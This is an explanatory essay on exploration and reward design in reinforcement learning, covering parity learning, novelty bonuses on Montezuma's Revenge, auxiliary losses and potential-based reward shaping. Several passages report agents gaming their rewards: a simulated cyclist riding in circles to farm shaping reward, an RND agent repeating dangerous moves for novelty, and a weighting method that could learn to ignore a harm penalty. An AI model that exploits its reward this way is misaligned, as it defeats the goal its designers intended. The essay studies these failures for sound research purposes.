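Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. If the learner's guessed subset is wrong by even one position, its predictions are right on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient training relies on small improvements, and here there are hardly any. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain that the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is exponentially small, so tiny errors can mask it.

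*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the problem of learning the parity of a hidden subset containing half the bits. Training on final answers alone takes exponentially many gradient updates. The paper proves that a simple network can learn the problem in a polynomial number of updates if it is also trained on intermediate answers, which give the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the whole subset. For 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets of 16, but the first intermediate answer depends on one of only 496 possible pairs of positions. Each later answer also combines just two earlier ones.

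In their experiment, a Transformer the size of BERT-base, an older language model, learned nothing about the 32-bit problem in two million steps of training on final answers. With the intermediate answers, it learned the problem easily. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer Transformer trained with intermediate answers can learn the problem in a single update. But the trainer has to know the hidden subset already to write those answers, just as a trainer who starts the learner near the end of the lock has to know most of the combination.

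Another option is to change the inputs so that individual bits give clues about which positions matter. Suppose the hidden subset has six positions and each bit is 1 only 10% of the time. If a bit in the subset is 1, the answer is "odd" 66% of the time, compared with 34% if it is 0. For a bit outside the subset, the figure is 37% either way. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, all of these figures would be 50%.

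Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that the order of such examples can matter. In their setting, fewer than about one example in d⁴ is easy, and the size of the hidden subset stays fixed as d grows. A network that trains on the easy examples first can learn in about d steps, while one that sees all the examples in random order needs at least about d², because the easy ones are then too rare to have much effect on any update. They proved the lower bound only for gradient descent with added noise, not for ordinary gradient descent.

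### Easy examples when only the final answer earns a reward

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning. Their model is given two chains of n points and a starting point on one of them. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain it started on. At first it is only slightly biased toward moving forward, and it sometimes jumps elsewhere.

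If the model starts far from the end of the chain, it almost always jumps at some stage and is then equally likely to finish on either chain. The reward therefore has nearly the maximum variance for a reward of 0 or 1, but small changes to the policy barely affect its average, so the gradient is exponentially small in n. If the model starts near the end, a slightly stronger preference for moving forward noticeably raises the success rate.

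Without easy examples, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. If a fixed share of the examples are easy, it learns to follow the chain in a time that grows roughly as n², and can then follow long chains too. The proof covers a one-layer model with exact gradients, but Ran-Milo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles was 52.9% after training only on those puzzles and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties.

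### Worst cases and pretrained models

A worst-case proof needs only one hard problem. In the lock, a near miss earns as little reward as a complete failure, and the hidden answer in Foster and colleagues' proof is just as hard to find. Many real tasks provide more clues, and the proofs do not show how many tasks or alignment signals resemble a lock.

Some of the results also apply only to particular algorithms. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can solve parity with about d examples and d³ steps. Other results are much broader. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Wies and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can learn certain problems from final answers alone, but a neural network can learn them with intermediate answers.

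Pretrained models also do not search at random. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) pretrained a Transformer on 50-bit parity problems, a quarter of which came with the working written out. After millions of examples, its most likely response was still a short guess, which was right about half the time. But it had learned to write out the working about a quarter of the time, and those longer answers were correct. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%.

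A simple version of the training shows why it can be so quick. Each round keeps the correct answers and teaches the model to imitate them. Long answers, which include the working, are always right, and short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. A model that at first writes out its working in 1 of every 1,000 answers would do so in more than half of them after ten rounds, if it samples enough answers to find the rare long ones. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning is efficient unless the worked examples are exponentially rare in the pretraining data.

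## Experiments with rewards for novelty

Exploration bonuses based on visit counts work well in the combination lock, but hardly any screen in a video game repeats exactly, so nearly all the counts would be zero or one. Researchers have spent about a decade looking for other ways to measure novelty, and their standard test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game.

### A game that gives almost no reward

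The first level of the game has 24 rooms full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to score any points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a network to estimate the value of each action and sometimes acts at random. In 2015, it scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

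The reward is rare but can be found by chance. A program that presses buttons at random gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps. Later methods reached about 2,500 points without any bonus, some of them after billions of frames. An average human player scores 4,753.

### Counting screens that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced exact counts with estimates. They trained a model to say how probable each screen was, given the screens so far. If seeing a screen once more raises its probability a lot, the screen must be fairly new. Writing ρ for the probability before that extra sighting and ρ′ for the probability after it, the estimated count is

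N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ),

and the learner receives a bonus of

0.05/√(N + 0.01).

A completely new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, one with an estimated count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a count of 100 earns about 0.005. The model treats similar screens alike, so a familiar room with an enemy in a slightly different place doesn't count as new.

With this bonus, a version of DQN learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. One run later scored 6,600 consistently.

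### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another way to measure novelty is to train a second network to predict what the learner will see next and use its error as the bonus. This is often called curiosity. The error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network learns.

But some things stay unpredictable however often the learner sees them. For example, the learner's prediction error never falls when it watches random static on a television, so it can earn a bonus forever by continuing to watch. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

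Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided predicting the future. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, g, trains on the screens the learner visits and tries to reproduce f's output. The bonus for a screen x is the squared difference between the two:

bonus(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The output of f is arbitrary, but it is always the same for the same screen, so the second network can learn to predict it. A large error usually means that the second network has had little training on similar screens.

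Burda and colleagues compared three agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*. One with no bonus averaged 2,497 points, one with RND averaged 8,152, and one with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen averaged only 400. The last agent ran into a version of the noisy-television problem. The game was set to repeat the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent spent its time going back and forth between two rooms.

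RND removes this trap because both rooms soon become familiar. A television that kept showing new pictures might still cause trouble, since each picture would be a new input. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards improvement in the network's predictions, which should be close to zero for static. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method started to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

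### The bonus becomes part of the goal

When an agent trains on the sum of the task reward and a novelty bonus, the policy that maximizes the sum may not maximize the task reward. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

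The researchers also changed how death affected the agent's expected novelty bonuses. If the bonuses stop at "game over", an agent that dies attempting a risky jump towards a new room loses all its future bonuses, so it may become too cautious. They therefore included the bonuses expected in the next game. This helped the agent find more rooms but removed much of its reason to stay alive, a change few designers would want in a finished system.

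Count-based bonuses shrink with experience, so in principle the task reward eventually dominates. In a large environment, that could take longer than is practical to train. A trainer can also remove the bonus and continue with the task reward alone. This restores the original objective, but the policy still starts from behaviour that the bonus helped to shape.

A novelty bonus can also be too weak to outweigh immediate rewards. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the points for opening nearer doors. The bonus from random network distillation (RND) was usually not enough to make the agent do this, so it finished the level only occasionally.

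### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) attributes the limits of novelty bonuses to two problems. In *detachment*, a learner uses up the bonus along one path, moves to another area and then has no incentive to return to where it left off. In *derailment*, a learner tries to return to a promising place, but the random actions it takes to explore keep it from getting there.

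Their algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with both by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, usually favouring those it has visited less.
2. Return there without any random exploration, for example by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the route to each, and replace old routes with better ones.

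The simplest version identifies new places by shrinking each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image and treating matching images as the same place. A second version uses knowledge of the game, namely the character's position, room, level and keys.

This search produces a list of moves that may fail if anything changes. Go-Explore therefore trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each and working backwards, as in the combination lock. Novelty guides the search, but the final policy trains on the game's own score.

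| Method | Year | Mean score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 |
| Estimated counts | 2016 | 3,700 |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | 2019 | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore, with knowledge of the game | 2019 | 666,474 |
| Go-Explore, improved version with knowledge of the game | 2020 | 1,731,645 |

The last score, from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), is above the human world record of 1.2 million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the methods used different amounts of play and only Go-Explore could load saved states. However, the paper also describes a version that uses a trained policy to return to each place instead of loading saved states, and this version explored even more efficiently.

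The same paper tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and was rewarded only for completing the task. An ordinary policy-gradient method found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a bonus based on counts rewarded the arm for touching the object, but didn't help because the arm never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes in 20 million frames, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

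Researchers now use *Montezuma's Revenge* mainly to compare how efficiently methods explore. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the best results so far by a method that uses no knowledge of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan run many copies of the game with random actions and restart failed copies from the one with the highest score, using RND's error to break ties. They then train a policy by working backwards along the best routes. They argue that training a policy to maximize a bonus is inefficient because the bonus keeps changing as the learner explores. Their search needed about a tenth as much play as standard bonus methods.

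Other recent work tests narrower improvements. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) added to Go-Explore a preference for places that border an unvisited, enclosed region. Go-Explore then reached such a room sooner in five of six comparisons, but these rooms are rare in the game and the score did not change. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent combines learned skills to reach the first key in a handful of decisions, instead of about 70 individual actions.

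### Rewarding language models for different answers

A simpler way to get varied answers from a language model is to sample with more randomness. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a way of exploring, along with entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for spreading its probability over more options. But the variety that randomness adds is not always useful, and entropy bonuses did not get models to solve the hard maths problems in experiments with a method called POPE.

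Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty using the model's own internal activity. They average the numbers in the model's last layer over a whole answer, which gives a vector h. The bonus for that answer is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where Σ combines the vectors of all the answers in the group, plus a small constant term. If seven of eight answers had identical vectors and the eighth was completely different, the seven would get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth would get about 1. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a multiple of this bonus.

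Such a bonus can produce an update even when all eight answers are wrong, but that update favours the most unusual wrong answer. The bonus helps only if unusual answers are more likely to lead to a correct one. It also compares answers only within the current group, so the same answer can receive it again in later rounds, whereas a room stops receiving a bonus once the learner has visited it many times.

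Tuyls and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model trained with a novelty bonus did as well with 80 answers as one trained with plain GRPO did with 256. Across three sets of problems, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer answers to match GRPO's result at 256. The model trained with plain GRPO did better than the original model for small k but worse for large k, because its answers became less varied. The bonus prevented that decline but slightly lowered results when k was low.

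They also used the measure without any training, to choose a varied set of answers from a large pool for checking. The strongest models almost always benefited, while weak ones, such as a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or got worse. The method also didn't help when they generated the pool with a lot of randomness. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel, as in the noisy television problem.

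It is hard to tell from this whether the bonus taught the model anything new. The trained model's answers were less probable under the original model than GRPO's were, so it was doing more than repeating the original's most probable answers. But the original model may still have been able to produce them, and much of the benefit at large k came from keeping abilities that GRPO would have suppressed. The bonus also depends on what the model has already learned, since the model's own activity determines which answers count as different. The Atari agents, in contrast, started with random weights and learned to get through rooms they could not get through before.

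### Training before there is any reward

In the 1920s, psychologists found that rats allowed to wander through a maze without food learned the route quickly once food appeared. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for a similar effect in language models. In the first phase, a model answers questions and training gives every answer an advantage of 1, whether or not it is correct. In the second phase, ordinary GRPO rewards correct answers.

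The first phase has no reward for novelty and reinforces whatever the model already does, so the name "exploration" overstates how much it explores. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded training only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
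| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without a reward, and adding rewards raised scores by only a further 0.4 to 3.1 points. These figures come from the saved version of each model with the best average on the test problems, which tends to inflate the results. Some of the tests are also very small. About four-fifths of the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, came from five additional correct answers on two competition tests.

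The improvement in the first, unrewarded phase probably comes mostly from drawing out existing abilities. The 8B Llama model scored 23.0% on a set of grade-school problems before training and 64.4% after this phase. The smaller 3B model scored 45.6% before training. The larger model seems unlikely to have known only half as much arithmetic, so its low initial score may partly reflect how it presented its answers.

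The training formula may also contribute. Raising the probability of every sampled answer equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one. But the formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, which on average favours shorter answers. The paper's own explanation is a theorem that assumes the policy has already moved towards better words than the starting model's. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the theorem guarantees only that the update does no harm.

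### Novelty and the intended goal

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21 of the 24. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point, because collecting keys opens doors and the rooms behind them are new. But the agents did not consistently score this well, since nothing rewarded them for continuing to collect things that had become familiar.

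In this game, seeking novelty happens to lead to points. An alignment signal may have no such connection with novelty. A novelty bonus could make the Minecraft assistant try many more arrangements of blocks, but an unwanted house can be just as new as the one the human has planned. Only the reward for helping that human differs between the two. Seeking novelty can bring a learner to situations where the alignment signal varies, and some methods explore this way before asking people for feedback. The learner still has to learn the goal from the signal.

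An alignment signal can also discourage exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot searching for survivors after a disaster. If its designers also penalize damage to the robot, it may learn not to search at all, because early in training it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone.

In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points but are very rare, and many ordinary actions lose a few points. Standard agents learn to stand still or pace near the start. A bonus for novelty did not fix this. The RND agent, which received the bonus, averaged −3 points, compared with 0 for the agent without it, and neither found any treasure.

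Go-Explore found the treasures, but training a policy on its routes required another change. Atari researchers commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so losing one point cancels out finding a treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues found that this made learning nearly impossible, so they instead multiplied all the rewards by 0.001, which kept their relative sizes. When given the character's position and room, the 2020 version averaged 102,571 points out of a possible 112,000. It could make all its early mistakes in a simulator, but a real rescue robot that searched the same way would damage itself.

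## Experiments with auxiliary losses and shaped rewards

Novelty bonuses do not depend on the task. Designers who know something about the task can give more specific help with an auxiliary loss or a shaped reward. An *auxiliary loss* trains the same network on an extra prediction or representation objective without changing the main reward. A *shaped reward* adds intermediate rewards meant to guide the learner to the goal, so it changes what the policy is rewarded for.

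### Learning from predictions when there is no reward

Suppose a network has shared layers that turn each screen of a game into features used by two outputs. One output chooses actions and the other predicts something about the next screen. Even when every rollout scores zero, the trainer can check the prediction at every step. If the network predicted 0.3 and the true value was 1, the squared error is 0.49 and its gradient is −1.4. A rollout of a thousand steps provides a thousand such corrections, which change the shared layers as well as the prediction output.

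The total loss is usually

L = L_RL + β · L_aux,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the prediction error and β sets how much the prediction counts. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the extra outputs are only for training and have no part in choosing actions afterwards.

The corrections can teach the network to recognise walls, doors and moving objects, but they don't show which action is better. A network with good features should need fewer rewards to learn what to do, though it still has to find those rewards some other way.

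The best-known early example is UNREAL, an agent built at DeepMind by Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. They added three tasks to A3C, a standard policy-gradient method of the time:

- *Pixel control* divides the middle of the screen into 400 small squares and learns, for each one, which actions would change it the most. The agent never follows these extra policies. They exist only to train the shared layers.
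- *Reward prediction* uses three recent frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare, the trainer picks examples so that half of them end in a reward.
- *Value replay* gives the network more practice at estimating future reward, using stored recent experience.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes and laser-tag games, A3C averaged 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87%. UNREAL also took about a tenth as many steps to reach A3C's best score. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores pulled up the mean. These figures come from the best three of many runs with different settings, so they overstate how well both agents typically perform.

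The choice of prediction mattered. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues tried training the network to reconstruct the whole screen instead. The agent learned faster at first but ended with a lower score than A3C alone. They suspected that training put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the picture, since the objects that gave rewards were rarely in view. An auxiliary loss can therefore harm the policy even though it doesn't change the reward. The two objectives share the same weights, and the weights that best satisfy both may not earn the most reward.

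### When prediction helps

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests auxiliary prediction on tasks where the agent must track a hidden state and is rewarded only for the outcome. Ordinary training worked poorly on a version called mod 5. The agent was then given an extra symbol at each step that carried a faint clue about the hidden state, and its network was trained to predict that symbol before seeing it. The average reward reached 0.93.

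Most of that improvement came from the clue itself, since agents that saw the symbol but did not have to predict it reached 0.90. The prediction loss made more difference on unfamiliar test cases, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80, though results varied between the five runs. On easier tasks, which agents could already learn with ordinary training, a prediction loss did not help and sometimes lowered the reward.

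*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports uneven results. Training a network to predict its own future features was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Its explanation is that the prediction preserves useful information when the reward provides little, but interferes when the reward is already informative. The method is still in use, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains three such predictions at once. Designers still have to test whether it helps on their own task, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with the Minecraft assistant.

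Auxiliary predictions often take little extra computation. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), they added 7.82% to the training time per pass and improved performance by an average of 16%. Predicting how other agents would move helped more than predicting rewards.

Predicting rewards works less well as an auxiliary task when rewards are rare. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as especially useful when rewards are not sparse. UNREAL can balance rewarding and unrewarding examples only if its store of the last 2,000 observations contains some rewards. If there are none, the network soon learns to predict zero every time, which is correct, and the auxiliary loss then provides as little training signal as the reward.

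A more radical approach is to learn the skills first and supply the reward afterwards. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) starts with recordings of movement that contain no rewards. It trains one network to describe each state s by a list of numbers, ψ(s), and another to follow a family of policies. Each policy has its own list of weights, z, and is trained to reach states where the weighted sum ψ(s)ᵀz is high. Each new task comes with a small set of states labelled with their rewards. A regression finds the z that best fits those labels, and the agent uses the matching policy without further training.

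Here the reward only has to pick out an existing policy, so it doesn't need to vary enough to teach one. But the recordings must contain the useful behaviour, the labelled states must include some that earn a reward, and a weighted sum of the features must be able to express that reward. Nakshbandi and colleagues improved an earlier version of the method by pushing each state's description to rely on fewer numbers. Average success on 45 maze, puzzle and robot-arm tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.4%.

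### Payments that can be collected in a loop

Shaped rewards offer more direct guidance. They may come from a rule the designer writes, from demonstrations, or from an overseer who approves individual steps. They can also give the wrong behaviour the highest reward.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

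Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four squares with a goal after the last one. Each move between squares earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. Going straight to the goal from the first square takes three moves between squares and then the final move, for a total reward of 97.

If the designer adds a reward of 3 for each ordinary move forward, riding straight to the goal now gives a total reward of 106. But moving back a square gives −1 and moving forward again gives 2, so each detour adds 1 to the total. Without a time limit, the cyclist can collect any amount of reward by going back and forth, and it stops collecting reward once it reaches the goal.

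### Why payments based on a potential cancel out

The remedy is to charge for moving back exactly what the agent earned for moving forward. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. With no discounting, γ = 1 and the payment is simply the change in potential.

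Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these payments never change which policies are best. The reason is clear from adding them up along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. After T moves, only the two ends remain:

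γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of every final state is zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every path from the same starting state therefore has its return shifted by the same amount. The average return of every policy from that state shifts by that amount too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In Klassen's example, potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four squares, and 0 for the goal, have the desired effect. A move forward still earns an extra 3 until the agent reaches the last square, but a move back now loses 3.

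| Route | Original reward | Extra 3 for each ordinary move forward | Potential-based payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about how the environment works, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, except one that only rescales the original reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

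The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes attempts the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the final state's potential stays in the total reward, and an agent may earn the most by finishing in a state that has a high potential but isn't the goal.

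### The same best policy can be just as hard to learn

The theorem says nothing about how quickly a learner will find the best policy. Some of the results on that question are discouraging.

Q-learning estimates the reward that will follow each action in each state, and these estimates are called Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values without changing the reward. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates, and whether this helps depends on the estimates it would otherwise have started with.

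Müller and Kudenko showed on a 25 × 25 grid, with a goal in one corner, that the benefit of a shaped reward can depend on the initial Q-values. They used the ideal potential, which is the true value of each square under the best policy. With this potential, every best move earns exactly zero and every other move earns less, so the agent should be able to spot a good move at once. It learned quickly when the Q-values started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 makes every untried move look better than the ones the agent has tried, so the agent keeps trying new ones. Starting at −1 makes a poor move look good compared with the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating that move.

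Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping does not change the expected policy-gradient update. From any state s onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, whichever action the agent takes next. The update depends on differences between actions, so a term that is the same for all of them averages out. Shaping can still make the updates more or less noisy, and an overly optimistic potential makes them noisier.

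Potential-based shaping doesn't help GRPO learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. All the answers in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to each answer's total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Li and Shi's reward for partial progress in theorem proving created differences between failed attempts only because each attempt kept the reward it had accumulated. The final states therefore had different potentials, and the shaping theorem's guarantee no longer applied. In this kind of training, shaping rewards that cancel completely are safe but can't get learning started, so any shaping reward that can must change how some policies are ranked.

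*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) makes this compromise deliberately. Its agent follows instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key, and gets a small bonus the first time it completes a relevant subtask, such as going to the red ball. The trainer subtracts all the bonuses at the end if the agent carries out the whole instruction, but lets the agent keep them if it fails. Subtracting them after failures too would have been theoretically sound, but every failed attempt would again have earned zero.

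To protect the original goal, they keep the bonuses so small that no failed attempt can earn as much as an optimal one. One of their rooms had 36 possible subtasks, and the slowest possible success earned 2 points. Ignoring discounting, each bonus would have to be less than 2/36, or about 0.056. The best policy stays the best, but the bonuses can change how the other policies rank. For example, a policy that always collects a few bonuses and then fails can score higher than one that goes straight for the goal and succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

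The bonuses sped up learning most when the hard part was reaching the right object or finding a key. They made no difference where the subtasks were nearly as hard as the full instruction, and very little where there were more than 1.5 million different instructions. The method also needed 15,000 pairs of positive and negative examples for each type of subtask.

*Reward redistribution* keeps the total reward of each attempt the same but gives it earlier. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) lines up a few successful demonstrations with a method biologists use to compare proteins. Events that the demonstrations share, such as picking up a key, probably matter, so the agent gets part of the reward when it reproduces them. A final correction makes the total match the original. The agent occasionally mined a diamond in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. The demonstrations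 provided information about those steps that the reward alone did not contain.

Potential-based shaping has a practical advantage even when it barely speeds up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping made learning only slightly faster, but changing the size of the shaping rewards did much less damage. A designer who is unsure how large to make those rewards may well prefer it.

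A designer can therefore add help without changing the goal, if "the goal" means the best possible policy. In practice, training stops long before the learner is guaranteed to have found that policy. What it has learned by then can depend on its first guesses, the noise in its updates and the rewards it happened to collect, even if the best policy is unchanged.

### Learning which hints to use

Gupta and colleagues tried to make imperfect hints safe by having the computer learn how much weight to give them. They start with a primary reward, which states what the designer wants, and an auxiliary reward, which contains the hints. The agent trains on a mixture:

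r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r_primary + φ₃(s) · r_auxiliary,

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are adjustable.

Training has two levels. The inner level trains a policy on the current mixture, and the outer level measures how much primary reward that policy earns and adjusts the mixture to raise it. The outer level also favours mixtures that work when the agent looks only a short way ahead, because they give more immediate guidance. Trying every mixture would be far too slow, so the method estimates how a small change in the mixture would alter the trained policy.

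They tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on MountainCar, where it must rock a weak car back and forth to get out of a valley. Higher scores are better in both.

| How the hints are used | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, hints to go fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
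| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based formula | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the poor results in the last row show what happens when potential-based shaping is used outside the theorem's conditions. The potential must depend only on the state, but the good hints rewarded particular actions. Suppose each good action has a hint value of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. After two good actions in a row, the formula gives a reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent is slightly penalized for continuing to act well. The same reversal can make bad hints useful. The hints to go fast may meet the theorem's condition, because a car's speed is part of its state. If they do, the goal was still the best place to go, and the agent never learned to reach it.

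The learned mixture also handled a reward that encouraged looping. In a small grid, the agent got 100 for reaching the goal and 50 each time it entered the centre square, so it had an incentive to circle the centre. The outer level learned to penalize visits to the centre instead of rewarding them.

Gupta and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run, with a primary reward for moving forward and an auxiliary penalty for using force. When they made the penalty four times as large, only versions of their method made progress. That is a good result if the penalty is just a hint about how to run. But if the auxiliary reward is an alignment signal, such as a penalty for harm, the same method could learn to ignore it whenever it conflicted with the task. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the alignment signal in the outer score as well.

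The outer level can't escape a flat reward either. If no mixture it tries leads to any primary reward, it has nothing to compare.

### The best reward for a limited learner

In this two-level method, the policy no longer trains on the reward that states the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned that idea into a general problem. Let F(h) be the designer's score for h, everything an agent does in its lifetime. The *optimal reward* is

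r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h comes from an agent that learns using r.

The average covers all the environments the agent might face. If the designer's own goal is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than that goal and may do better.

Singh and colleagues tested reward functions on an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes of food. The agent had to open a closed box and eat the food immediately, before it escaped. The designer's score was the number of times the agent ate. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, even though opening boxes did not count towards the score.

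The effect was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. During that time, a reward based only on eating was the same for good and bad behaviour. An agent given this reward mostly waited beside one box. With the better reward, the agent learned to run between the boxes and open them, so it was ready when the food appeared. But the extra reward had to be the right size, because some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often and eat less.

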